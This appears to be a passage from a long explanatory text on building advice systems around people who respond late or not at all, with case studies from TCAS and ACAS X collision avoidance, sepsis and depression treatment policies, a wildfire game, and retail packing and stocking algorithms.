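A pilot who gets a collision warning usually has less than a minute and only one attempt to respond, unlike a player in a kitchen game, who can retry a misused tip in the next round. The warning therefore has to suit the way pilots already respond.

Regulators require large passenger and cargo aircraft to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS. It tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and alerts the crew to traffic that may become a threat. If a collision looks likely, it issues a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The pilot has to carry out the advisory because TCAS doesn't fly the aircraft.

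### A pilot with a fixed reaction time

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains how TCAS chooses an advisory. TCAS projects both aircraft forward in straight lines, then calculates what would happen if the pilot waited five seconds and accelerated steadily into a standard climb or descent. It picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft when they are closest, then the gentlest instruction in that direction that leaves enough distance.

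This assumption is more modest than assuming optimal play because it allows for a delay, but it still requires the pilot to respond, and to do so on time. At 1,500 feet per minute an aircraft climbs 25 feet every second, so a pilot who reacts after ten seconds instead of five will be about 125 feet below the planned height. The standard definition of a near mid-air collision is two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, so a five-second lapse can determine whether one occurs.

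TCAS keeps updating its calculations and can strengthen or reverse an advisory if the encounter doesn't go as predicted. When both aircraft carry the system, the two units coordinate so that one crew gets an advisory to climb and the other to descend.

TCAS coordinates its advisories between aircraft, so each crew's advisory is good advice only if the other crew follows theirs. In July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were converging over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The airliner's crew received a TCAS advisory to climb, and the cargo crew received one to descend. An air traffic controller, who didn't know about the advisories, told the airliner to descend, and its crew obeyed the controller. The cargo crew followed their advisory, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. Katz and colleagues say that one factor in the accident was how TCAS performs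 when people don't behave as it assumes.

### Planning for late responses

In the years before 2011, researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory worked on replacing the hand-written rules of TCAS with advice calculated from a Markov decision process. Their early designs still assumed that the pilot responded to every advisory in a fixed way. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer (2011) modeled the response as random.

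Their model measures costs instead of rewards. A near miss costs 1, a first alert costs 0.01, and strengthening or reversing an advisory costs about the same as a first alert. At these prices, an alert is worth issuing if it lowers the chance of a near miss by more than about one percentage point. The expected cost J of issuing advisory a in state s is

J(s, a) = C(s, a) + E[ min over a′ of J(s′, a′) ]

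where C is the immediate cost. The "min" resembles the "max" in the formula for Q*, but it applies to the system's own later advisories, which the system really does control. The pilot's behaviour is inside the expectation E, as one of the things that make the next state uncertain. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's general model also treats the recommendation as the action, but its person decides afresh at every step whether to comply. A pilot here who has started to follow an advisory keeps following it while it stays in force.

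After a first advisory, the pilot has a 1/6 chance of starting to respond in each second. The average delay is five seconds, the same as in TCAS, but one pilot in six responds at once and about one in six takes ten seconds or more. If the advisory changes, the chance of responding to the new one is 1/4 per second, and the average delay is three seconds.

Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer built two models of pilot response, which differ in what a pilot does before responding to a changed advisory. They named them "linear" and "quadratic" after how the number of response states grows with the number of advisories. The linear model has 13 states, which record only whether the pilot is following the current advisory. If the advisory switches from "descend" to "climb", the model assumes that a pilot who doesn't respond at once stops following any advisory. The quadratic model has 49 states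 because it also records which earlier advisory the pilot may still be following. In that model, a pilot who was descending has a 3/4 chance each second of continuing to descend after the advisory changes to "climb".

This changes the best advice. For example, two aircraft may be in level flight when one pilot begins to follow an advisory to descend. If the other aircraft is below, the system may need to reverse the advisory. The quadratic design reverses it over a wider range of altitudes and times than the linear design, because in its model the pilot may keep descending towards the other aircraft for several seconds and needs the extra time. In the linear model, a pilot who misses the reversal stops descending, which is much safer.

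The designs also differ in whether they tell this pilot to descend faster. The linear design never does so in this situation, because its model assumes a 3/4 chance that the new instruction will make the pilot stop complying. The quadratic design sometimes does, because in its model a pilot who misses the new instruction continues the old descent. Both models assume a 1/4 chance that the pilot accepts the new instruction, so the advice differs only because of what the pilot does otherwise.

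### Inferring whether the pilot is complying

The system can't see the pilot's intentions, but it can see how fast the aircraft is climbing or descending. It therefore keeps a probability for each possible response state and updates it every second using Bayes' rule:

new probability ∝ fit with the observed vertical speed × probability predicted by the response model

For example, in the response model, the chance that the pilot is complying just after a first advisory to descend is 1/6, or odds of 1 to 5. Suppose the aircraft then starts to sink in a way that is 20 times as likely if the pilot is complying as if they aren't. The odds become 20 to 5, or a probability of 80%. The system weights the penalties for each advisory by these probabilities and issues the advisory with the lowest average penalty.

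In an encounter simulated by Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, the expected cost after 19 seconds is 0.044 for advising a descent, 0.046 for issuing no advisory and 0.055 for advising a climb, so their system advises a descent. Two seconds later it strengthens the advisory. Once the pilot begins to respond, the system takes ten seconds to reach a 95% probability that the pilot is responding. The aircraft pass 441 feet apart vertically. With TCAS, the first advisory comes six seconds later and the encounter ends in a near miss. The simulated pilot responded to first advisories after exactly five seconds, the delay assumed in TCAS, so the near miss was due to the late alert and not an unexpected response.

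### When the pilot differs from the model

The main test used half a million simulated encounters, based on nine months of radar recordings. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer tried three optimised designs and TCAS with three kinds of simulated pilot: one who always responds on schedule, and one who behaves according to each of the random models. These are the near misses per 100,000 encounters:

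| Design | Punctual pilot | Linear-model pilot | Quadratic-model pilot | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for a punctual pilot | 5.8 | 14.0 | 9.3 | 11.5% |
| Optimised for the linear model | 5.9 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 12.9% |
| Optimised for the quadratic model | 7.3 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 13.0% |
| TCAS | 11.3 | 26.9 | 20.6 | 47.5% |

The design that assumes a punctual pilot works very well when pilots are punctual, but its near misses rise by 142% with linear-model pilots. The design that assumes a linear-model pilot works almost as well with punctual pilots and about twice as well with linear-model ones. It alerts in 12.9% of encounters instead of 11.5%, which seems a small increase for the added protection when pilots respond slowly.

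Allowing for some variation in how pilots respond was what mattered, and the designer doesn't seem to need exactly the right model of the pilot. With quadratic-model pilots, the linear design led to slightly fewer near misses than the design made for them, although the difference is too small to mean much. Both designs reversed advisories two to five times as often as the design for punctual pilots, but only in roughly one encounter in a thousand.

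TCAS did worse than all three optimised designs even when pilots responded on time, so its assumption about response times can't fully explain the gap. The simulation also left out realistic sensor noise, which a real system has to handle. Simulated pilots could respond too late, but none chose to ignore an advisory.

### What recorded flights show

Pilots ignore many advisories. In *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, Londner and Moss (2018) analysed 80,955 encounters in which the first advisory was to climb or descend. Radars around large US airports recorded these encounters between 2008 and 2016. Londner and Moss counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached a vertical speed of at least 400 feet per minute in the advised direction within 15 seconds.

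By this measure, pilots complied 56% of the time. If every pilot had a 1/6 chance of responding in each second, about 94% would respond within 15 seconds. The random models are more realistic than a fixed delay, but they still greatly overestimate how many pilots respond at all.

Compliance depended heavily on the situation:

| Situation | Share of encounters | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| All encounters | 100% | 56% |
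| Advisory to descend | 37% | 77% |
| Advisory to climb | 64% | 44% |
| Approach to parallel runways | 32% | 45% |
| Advisory opposes the aircraft's current climb or descent | 35% | 29% |
| Parallel approach, and advisory opposes current motion | 16% | 7% |

Pilots were also less likely to comply when the other aircraft was close horizontally. Londner and Moss suggest that pilots are more likely to have the aircraft in sight when it is that close.

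Ignoring an advisory is often reasonable. US crews are generally instructed to comply, but they may decline if they think complying would be dangerous, or if they can see the other aircraft and are sure of staying clear of it. An earlier analysis cited by Londner and Moss found that TCAS issued 51% of its advisories when the aircraft were already safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. On a parallel approach, a pilot who obeys an advisory to climb has to abandon the landing, often because of an aircraft plainly visible and lined up with the other runway.

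The 56% figure may also overstate how many pilots acted on the advice. An aircraft already descending at 700 feet per minute when TCAS issues an advisory to descend counts as complying even if the pilot does nothing. For pilots on a parallel approach who were close to another aircraft and already descending at 500 to 1,000 feet per minute, measured compliance with an advisory to descend was 99.98%, presumably because most were continuing to land.

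Londner and Moss then simulated almost four million encounters to test whether variation in compliance affects collision risk. In one model every pilot had a 66% chance of complying, while in the second the chance depended on the situation but still averaged 66%. The collision risk that remained with TCAS was 21% higher in the second model if both aircraft had the system, and 11% higher if only one did.

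This is because predicted compliance tended to be lower where complying would have done more good. For example, if following an advisory prevents 10 near misses per 100 encounters of one type and 50 per 100 of another, equally common type, then 66% compliance in both prevents about 20 near misses per 100 encounters. If compliance is instead 82% in the first type and 50% in the second, the average is still 66%, but advisories prevent only about 17.

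The true effect could be smaller. Some of the lowest compliance rates came from recorded encounters in which the pilots could probably see each other and were in no danger. The simulation applied the same rates to aircraft on course for a head-on collision, where pilots might take an advisory more seriously. Radar data can't show whether they do, because real encounters that would end in a near miss without TCAS are very rare.

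Londner and Moss point out that better predictions of compliance could change which advisory is best. A climb might be safer if the pilot complies, but a descent might be safer overall because pilots are more likely to follow the advisory. Suppose a climb would prevent 40 near misses per 100 encounters if every pilot complied, and a descent would prevent 36. Away from parallel approaches, pilots complied with 58% of advisories to climb and 69% of advisories to descend. At those rates, a climb would prevent about 23 near misses and a descent about 25, so the system should advise a descent.

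But these averages could mislead a designer. Pilots comply less with advisories to climb partly because those advisories more often oppose what the aircraft is already doing. For aircraft in nearly level flight, one to two nautical miles from the other aircraft, compliance was 57% for climbs and 59% for descents. At those rates the climb would still be better, by about 23 to 21. The system needs data on how pilots respond in the situation at hand.

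### The successor system, ACAS X

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supported the development of ACAS X, a successor to TCAS. Its version for large aircraft, ACAS Xa, gives the same kinds of vertical advisories as TCAS but chooses them using a table of precomputed scores. Katz and colleagues report that the underlying model includes a random pilot delay with a geometric distribution, meaning that the pilot has the same chance of responding in each second. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer used the same kind of delay. The model therefore accounts for slow pilots, but a geometric delay alone doesn't represent a pilot who has decided not to comply.

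Outsiders can't easily check the details. Stroeve points out in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* that the published standard for ACAS Xa leaves out the decision model and costs its developers used to generate the tables.

ACAS Xa has regulatory approval, but airlines don't have to use it. The FAA has issued a technical standard that manufacturers can build to. A European Union (2025) regulation requires larger turbine-powered aeroplanes to carry either the current version of TCAS or ACAS Xa. The regulation took effect in March 2025, as FlightGlobal reported.

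Pressure to require ACAS X in the US grew after an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. In February 2026, the US accident investigator, the NTSB (2026), asked the FAA to require it on new aircraft and to require retrofits on existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS. The proposed ALERT Act would be slower, since it would have the FAA set up a committee to develop recommendations for requiring ACAS Xa, according to a summary from the House Armed Services Committee. In July 2026, the NTSB's chairwoman was still calling for the FAA and others to carry out all 50 recommendations from the investigation (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*).

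EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) provides the most relevant evidence on whether the new system, ACAS Xa, copes better than TCAS when pilots do not comply. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, simulated close encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. The safety benefit of ACAS Xa was 16% to 24% greater than that of TCAS when all pilots followed their advisories on the standard schedule, and about 47% greater when one pilot ignored them. ACAS Xa also issued about 60% fewer advisories.

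The larger gain with an unresponsive pilot fits a design that doesn't rely on pilots responding on time. However, ACAS Xa also tracks aircraft differently from TCAS and alerts at different times, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the pilot model. TCAS did slightly better in one group of encounters, those between 5,000 and 13,500 feet with both aircraft equipped.

The drop in advisories might also improve compliance, if pilots ignore TCAS partly because so many of its advisories are needless. Katz and colleagues note that unnecessary alerts can make pilots distrust the system. EUROCONTROL's simulated pilots either always complied or never did, so its results don't include any such effect.

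Stroeve, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, argues that validation studies have represented pilots too simply. These studies usually simulate encounters where both pilots respond on schedule and others where one doesn't respond, then combine the results. This leaves out cases where neither pilot responds, and differences in how quickly and strongly pilots respond. In Stroeve's simulations, which varied pilots' behaviour and sensor errors together, pilot performance mattered far more than whether the aircraft had TCAS or ACAS Xa.

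Stroeve also warns that developers adjust a system repeatedly until it does well in simulations, so it can become fitted to the assumptions in those simulations. Certifying authorities therefore need tests with independent assumptions.

### Making the assumption true

Airlines could make pilots respond as the system's designers expect, for example through training and procedures, instead of relying on advice designed for unreliable pilots. Procedures require pilots to put a resolution advisory ahead of an air traffic controller's instructions. Once controllers know that a crew is responding to an advisory, they must stop giving that aircraft instructions to keep it separated from others. Crews who follow these procedures would avoid the conflict that led to the Überlingen collision.

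US crews already had general instructions to comply, so the radar data suggest that instructions alone haven't made compliance reliable. More training might help pilots who are slow or unsure, but it is less likely to persuade those who can see the other aircraft and think the advisory is wrong.

Automation can respond to an advisory in place of the pilot. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) describes a capability on Airbus aircraft that links the collision avoidance system to the autopilot. If the autopilot is on, it flies the advisory. Otherwise, the cockpit display guides the pilot through the manoeuvre. The *Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* (2011), from Europe's air traffic research programme, SESAR, called automatic responses a promising solution. It also found that, in high-altitude encounters, a weaker manoeuvre than TCAS is designed around is better than withholding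 the advisory to climb, as TCAS then did.

But full compliance has a drawback while many advisories are unnecessary. On parallel approaches, 92% of the advisories that pilots ignored were instructions to climb, and an autopilot that followed them all would have abandoned many safe landings. Reducing needless alerts therefore matters more when advisories are executed automatically, because no pilot would filter them out.

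Perfect compliance by both aircraft can also create new problems. Stroeve simulated remotely piloted aircraft that strictly followed guidance from ACAS Xu, the version for drones, on how to stay well clear of each other. Some pairs got stuck in a "livelock", in which both kept manoeuvring and neither could get past.

Simulations by Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer allow a rough comparison between changing pilots' behaviour and changing the advice. The design for punctual pilots led to 14.0 near misses per 100,000 encounters when the pilots followed the linear model. Making those pilots punctual would reduce the figure to 5.8. Switching to the linear design instead would reduce it to 7.2, about four fifths of the same improvement.

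That comparison covers only pilots who respond late. If a pilot never responds, no advisory for that aircraft will help, and the other aircraft has to avoid the collision by itself. Automation has a clearer advantage in such cases, if it is installed and switched on in the aircraft whose pilot would have ignored the advice.

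## Offering several acceptable actions instead of one

Pilots sometimes ignore a collision warning because they can see that the other aircraft is no threat. In less urgent tasks, an adviser can use what people know by recommending several actions and letting them choose. A doctor offered two drugs that work about equally well can consider side effects, cost and the patient's wishes, which the system's rewards usually leave out. The engine in hand-and-brain chess similarly names a type of piece and lets its partner pick the move.

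The designer still has to decide which actions are good enough to offer. That depends on what the person does afterwards, and at the next step they will again choose from a set.

### Scoring a set by its worst choice

Milani Fard and Pineau (2011), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, proposed policies that offer a set of actions in each state. They make no assumption about how the person picks from the set. Instead, they score each action as if the person will pick the worst action on offer at every later step:

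Q^Π(s, a) = R(s, a) + λ E[ min over a′ in Π(s′) of Q^Π(s′, a′) ]

Π(s′) is the set offered in the next state and λ is the discount factor. Apart from the discount, this is the formula for Q* with the "max" over all actions replaced by a "min" over the offered ones. A designer can solve it by reversing the sign of every reward and running a standard program for finding the best policy, which will then find the worst one.

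The designer also chooses a tolerance, ζ. With ζ = 0.1, the sets are acceptable if the worst-case result from every state is at least 90% of the optimal result from that state.

Suppose a doctor can choose surgery, which gives a result worth 100, or medication, which requires choosing a dose the next day. A high dose gives 90 and a low dose 81. Under Q*, medication is worth 90, which is within 10% of surgery, and the low dose is within 10% of the high dose. A designer who built the sets from Q* would therefore offer both treatments and both doses. But a doctor who picks medication and then the low dose ends up with 81, a loss of 19%. Ten choices in a row, each within 10% of the best available, could leave only 35% of the best result.

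Worst-case scoring reveals the problem. If the doctor may choose either dose, medication is worth 81 and must be removed. If the system offers only the high dose, medication is worth 90 and can stay. The system can safely keep medication or offer both doses, but it can't do both, so the designer can't decide what to offer in each state separately. Milani Fard and Pineau look for the safe arrangement that offers the most actions in total. Search time grows exponentially with the size of the problem, although their search could handle a few hundred state-action pairs.

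Losses can be even worse if the task allows people to go backwards. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which finishing a task is worth 1 and each period of delay reduces that by 10%. Someone who could finish now could also step back, return and finish two periods late, for 0.81, so a set built from Q* with a tolerance of 20% includes stepping back. But someone who steps back every time never finishes and gets nothing.

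Tang and colleagues also bound the loss from sets built from Q*. If every offered action has a Q* within ε of the best one, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − λ). This follows from the accounting identity behind the kitchen tips, which adds up the loss at each decision. With a discount factor λ of 0.99, the total can be 100 times ε. Sets built from Q* can therefore be safe, but a designer who wants to lose no more than 5 points overall can offer only actions whose Q* is within 0.05 of the best.

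All this assumes that the designer's model of the task is right. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) extends the guarantee by requiring that every policy allowed by the sets be close to optimal under each plausible model.

### Depression treatments and a word search

Milani Fard and Pineau tried their method on data from a trial with more than 4,000 depressed patients, who could go through up to four rounds of treatment. The model had 19 treatments, and described a patient by the round and one of four levels of severity. The goal was remission. If the best plan gives a 50% chance of remission, a tolerance of 2% means that the worst permitted plan gives at least 49%. These are the numbers of treatments offered in the second round:

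| Tolerance | Mildest | Mild to moderate | Moderate to severe | Most severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.5% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2% | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Milani Fard and Pineau suggest showing doctors the treatments for every tolerance, so that a doctor can use a small tolerance when relying on the system and a larger one when relying on their own judgment. They didn't test this with doctors, but they did test sets of acceptable actions on people who played a game on a version of Wikipedia made for schools. Players had ten clicks to reach as many pages as possible containing a target word. After each click, the game searched for the clicked word together with a keyword from the page, and opened one of the top eight results at random.

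One group played unaided. For another, the computer highlighted words from a set with a tolerance of 10%, but players could still click on anything. The table gives the average number of pages found:

| Target word | Computer alone | People alone | People with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 1.88 | 1.94 | 2.63 |
| Military | 4.72 | 4.86 | 5.61 |
| Book | 3.77 | 3.67 | 4.39 |
| Animal | 2.50 | 3.18 | 3.42 |

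The hints significantly helped with every word except "animal", where the computer did worse than people. This is good evidence that people could combine their own knowledge with the hints. But no group saw only the words from the single best action, so the experiment can't show whether people did better with a set than they would have with one recommendation.

### Sepsis treatment from hospital records

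Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ dysfunction. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an earlier system, the AI Clinician, that suggests one dose of each for every four-hour period. Tang and colleagues borrowed much of the AI Clinician's setup but offered sets of doses to choose from.

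Their algorithm first estimates the best achievable value of each state, V*, from patients' records. It then goes through the records again, one four-hour step at a time:

1. In the state the patient reached, it forms a set of the treatments whose current worst-case value is at least (1 − ζ) times V*.
2. It takes the lowest value in that set, discounts it and adds the reward for the step.
3. It moves its estimate for the treatment the patient had just received a little towards this total.

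If no treatment qualifies for the set, the algorithm uses the value of the best treatment instead. It doesn't need a model of how patients respond, so it can handle much larger problems than Milani Fard and Pineau's search can.

Tang and colleagues prove that this works if no state can recur and no reward is negative. Otherwise there may be no consistent answer. In the example of the person who can step back, stepping back is worth 0.81 if it isn't in the set, so it qualifies. Adding it lowers its worst-case value to 0, so it no longer qualifies. The algorithm can then keep adding and removing it indefinitely.

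The records covered 20,940 patients, whom the researchers sorted into 750 states. The 25 treatments combined five levels of fluids with five of vasopressors, and in each state the system considered only treatments that doctors had used there at least five times. The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death. The proof doesn't cover this task because patients can return to an earlier state and death has a negative reward.

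With a tolerance of 5%, half of the states had more than one acceptable treatment. The treatments offered for a state usually involved similar doses. Healthier patients had more treatments to choose from, which Tang and colleagues suggest may be because the choice matters less when a patient is stable. The tolerance probably contributed too, because it is a percentage of the best expected result for the state. It allows a loss of 4.5 points if that result is 90, but only 1 point if it is 20. Tang and colleagues chose a percentage because a loss that a healthy patient can bear might be devastating for a sick one.

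They used two methods to estimate how patients would have fared:

| Treatment policy | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Best single treatment in each state | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| Any treatment in the set, 5% tolerance | 84.3 | 89.7 |

Patients' actual results under their own doctors averaged 73.1.

None of these patients' doctors had received the advice. Both methods give more weight to patients whose doctors happened to choose what the system would have recommended, and use a model's predictions to reduce the error. Tang and colleagues also had to specify how often a doctor would follow the advice, and they assumed 99% of the time in every four-hour period. The average stay in intensive care was about 57 hours, or 14 periods. At that rate, a doctor has an 87% chance of staying within the sets throughout an average stay. At 80% adherence, the chance is 4%. The estimates therefore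 describe doctors who keep following the advice, and could be badly wrong for a doctor who accepts one suggestion and then returns to their usual practice.

The estimates also look too good. Ignoring discounting, a value of 73 means that about 87% of patients survive, and a value of 92 means 96%. Deaths would fall by about 70%, an extraordinary effect for changing the doses of two standard treatments. The estimates are likely inflated in part because doctors give more treatment to patients who look sicker, and the records don't contain everything the doctors saw. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that such evaluations are unreliable, and they were mainly trying to find reasonable alternatives rather than the best treatment for sepsis.

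### Doctors with one option or several

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment, which tested whether doctors choose well from a set of treatments. In it, 228 US critical care physicians read descriptions of up to six difficult cases. A different AI system, trained on newer records, estimated the risk of death for each of twelve treatments based on similar patients. The physicians saw its advice in one of three formats, and each also decided one case without help. Five sepsis experts had rated the possible treatments in advance.

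| Format | Optimal decisions | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the advice formats did significantly better than giving no advice. Giving a single recommendation did significantly better than naming options to avoid, but its lead over naming options to consider could be due to chance.

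Physicians who got a poor single recommendation often chose a neighbouring dose, which was usually better. Those who got several options picked one of them more often than unaided physicians did, whether or not the options were good. Some found it confusing to see very different treatments side by side, and one wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence."

This is a problem for the idea that people will use their own knowledge to pick the best action in a set. However, the system always offered the two or three treatments with the lowest predicted risk, even if one was clearly better than the others. Sets limited to treatments with nearly equal predicted risk might be less confusing, and better advice might have changed the results. Each case ended after one decision, so the experiment didn't test later errors.

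The same study also gives a reason to be cautious about estimates from hospital records. In the records of 6,928 patients, the system's recommendations had a higher estimated value overall than the doctors' decisions. But this advantage disappeared for patients whose reasonable treatment options differed widely, the group for whom doctors would most want advice.

Testing such systems on real patients is harder. In a registered study listed in Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, senior intensive care doctors are to evaluate the AI Clinician as it runs in real time.

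### Narrowing choices in a wildfire game

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, went further by preventing people from choosing any action outside the set. Their 1,600 online participants each played ten rounds of a game in which a fire spreads across a 10-by-10 grid of forest tiles. At each step, the player puts out one burning tile, which saves its neighbours but not the tile itself. The player's score is the number of healthy tiles left when the fire ends.

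The researchers trained an AI agent to play the game alone. Its scores for the burning tiles are estimates of Q*. The system rescales them in each state so that the best tile gets 1 and the worst gets 0. It offers every tile within ε of the best and fades out the others. If ε is 0, the player can only choose the agent's tile (apart from a small random element), and if ε is 1, the player can choose any burning tile.

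Unlike Milani Fard and Pineau's tolerance, this ε doesn't limit the player's losses. The rescaling exaggerates small differences when all the tiles are about equally good and shrinks large ones when one tile is vital. Straitouri and colleagues instead find the best ε by trying different values and measuring how well people do.

Trying every value of ε equally often would waste many games. The system therefore adds a small random boost to the scores of all tiles except the best, so that a slight change in ε changes people's average result only slightly. If one value does badly, nearby values probably do badly too. The tuning algorithm splits the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, tests the middle of each, drops the intervals that do much worse than the best one, and splits the rest again.

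People did best with ε between about 0.08 and 0.12. Their results were 29.65% better than those of people playing alone and 2.31% better than the agent's. The reward counts tiles that catch fire, so these percentages seem to describe reductions in damage. If so, the agent alone would have reduced the damage by about 28% compared with people alone, and the players' choices would have added less than two percentage points.

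That gain may be real, since people also beat the agent at several other values of ε. But it is probably a little overstated, because the researchers picked the best range using the same games they used to measure the gain.

The system builds its sets from Q*, yet it seems to avoid much of the harm that Q* can cause. One reason is that the algorithm tunes ε on real people's results, so it would choose a smaller value if players often made serious mistakes with larger sets. Another is that the system also narrows every later choice. Smaller sets bring people's later play closer to the agent's, which makes the assumption behind the scores more accurate.

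Neither reason would help if the system controlled only the first step. In the earlier choice between the risky option A and the safe option B, A has the higher Q*, so the system can offer A alone or both options, whatever the value of ε. It can't rule out A, even for a person who usually gets the next step wrong and so needs to choose B.

### What each method needs to know about the person

| Method | Assumption about the person's choices | Information needed about people |
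|---|---|---|
| Milani Fard and Pineau; Tang and colleagues | They may pick the worst action in the set but never leave it | None |
| Straitouri and colleagues | The interface keeps them within the set | Results from many complete games |

Worst-case scoring protects people whose habits the designer knows nothing about, but it produces small sets of acceptable actions. In the example of surgery and medication, a doctor who picks at random from both treatments and both doses gets 92.75 on average, which is within 10% of the best result. Worst-case scoring still rules out one of the four options, because a doctor might always pick the worst.

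*Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Chambaz and Shalit, 2026) takes a less pessimistic approach. It evaluates a set of actions using a "choice function", which describes how a clinician would pick from the set, and applies this method to trauma care and in-vitro fertilisation. The method could justify larger sets, but only if the designer can predict how clinicians choose.

Worst-case scoring considers only the worst action in the set, not the worst action the person might take. If a set contains only one action, the "min" and the "max" are the same, so the method assumes that the person will take that action. Half of the sepsis states had only one action in their set.

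The five-state example of partial adherence shows how this can go wrong. With a tolerance of 10%, the system would offer both the usual route through State 3, worth 0.5, and the new one through State 2, worth 0.55. In State 2 it would offer only the move to State 4, because State 5 is worth nothing. The worst-case value of this advice is 0.5 if the person takes only the offered actions, but someone who chooses State 2 and then goes on to State 5 out of habit gets only 0.05. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's worst-case adherence covers this case because it allows for people rejecting the advice altogether.

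A set of acceptable actions also doesn't show which later steps each one depends on. A doctor might choose medication over surgery because it is less invasive, without knowing that it is a good choice only if the patient gets the high dose the next day. The system will recommend that dose the next day, but a different doctor may be on duty, or the patient may refuse it. The system could note beside each option what it requires later, so that the doctor could judge whether that was likely to happen.

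## Packing, pension and health advice that people do not carry out

Most research on advice that people don't carry out concerns decisions where little can go wrong after the person has chosen, such as which box a warehouse worker uses or how a saver divides a pension between funds. These studies can measure how often people ignore advice and how much worse the results are when they do, but they can't test the assumption that people act optimally later. An app that prescribes exercise is different, because each request can change how willing the patient is to follow the next one.

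### Boxes that workers swap

Workers in the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, receive instructions generated by an algorithm on which items to pack in which box and in what order. The algorithm is designed to minimize wasted space. Workers don't follow the instructions for 5.8% of packages, typically because they switch to a larger box, which takes extra time and material.

Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, distinguish two reasons why workers depart from an algorithm's packing instructions. Sometimes the worker has information that the algorithm lacks and finds a better solution. In other cases the prescribed packing would work, but the worker can't reproduce it exactly or doesn't want to.

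The researchers trained a model to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and the algorithm adjusted its instructions for those packages in advance.

Suppose a small, tightly filled box takes 60 seconds to pack, or 90 if the worker gives up and fetches a larger one. Starting with the larger box takes 66 seconds. The small box is faster if the worker fills it as instructed, but if the chance of giving up is above 20%, the larger box is faster on average.

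The experiment ran for two weeks in 2018, with 757 workers and 782,360 packages, and randomly assigned orders to the old algorithm or the new one. For targeted packages, the new algorithm reduced the rate of switching to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8% and cut average packing time by 4.5%.

Neither figure applies to the whole warehouse. If workers deviate on 5.8% of all packages and on 29.5% of the targeted ones, at most a fifth of packages are targeted. Unless those take much longer to pack than the rest, the overall saving in packing time was less than 1%. Even so, at Alibaba's scale the algorithm could save more than $2.6 million a year, according to Miller (2020), *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*.

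The packing time is better evidence of a benefit than the drop in switching, because an algorithm can lower its refusal rate by recommending what people would have done anyway, as the players' own tip did in the kitchen game. The new algorithm may also waste cardboard. Under the old one, workers didn't switch to a larger box for about 70% of the targeted packages, so prescribing larger boxes for all of them would use more material than necessary on most.

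### Merchants who overrule a stocking tool

The Alibaba researchers treated workers' departures from the advice mainly as something to prevent. Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha instead measured whether such departures were mistakes, in a year-long experiment with a US car parts retailer described in George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

The retailer's algorithm flagged underperforming parts for removal from its stores, based on information such as local car registrations, the weather and each product's history. Buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations and kept the parts on the shelves. In the experiment, which covered more than 30,000 products, the company followed the buyers' decisions in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random.

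Stores that honoured the buyers' decisions were 5.77% less profitable. But for parts that were new to the market, the buyers' decisions raised profitability by more than 23%. The overall result was negative because the vast majority of parts were mature or in decline, and the algorithm did better on those.

Kesavan and Kushwaha think the buyers did well with new parts because these have no sales history for an algorithm to learn from. Dealers repair cars that are under warranty and get the parts from the original manufacturers, so those manufacturers learn early which parts are selling. The buyers talk to these manufacturers regularly.

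A single adherence level would hide this difference between new and old parts. A retailer that made its buyers accept every recommendation would gain on old parts but lose on new ones, so it would do better to let them overrule the algorithm only on new parts. The experiment tested the cost of ignoring advice but not of later errors, since a buyer who removes a part from a shelf has nothing difficult to do afterwards.

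A later experiment at a spare-parts chain gave merchants a different kind of control by letting them change the demand forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm. This raised profitability by 4.92% compared with full automation (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*).

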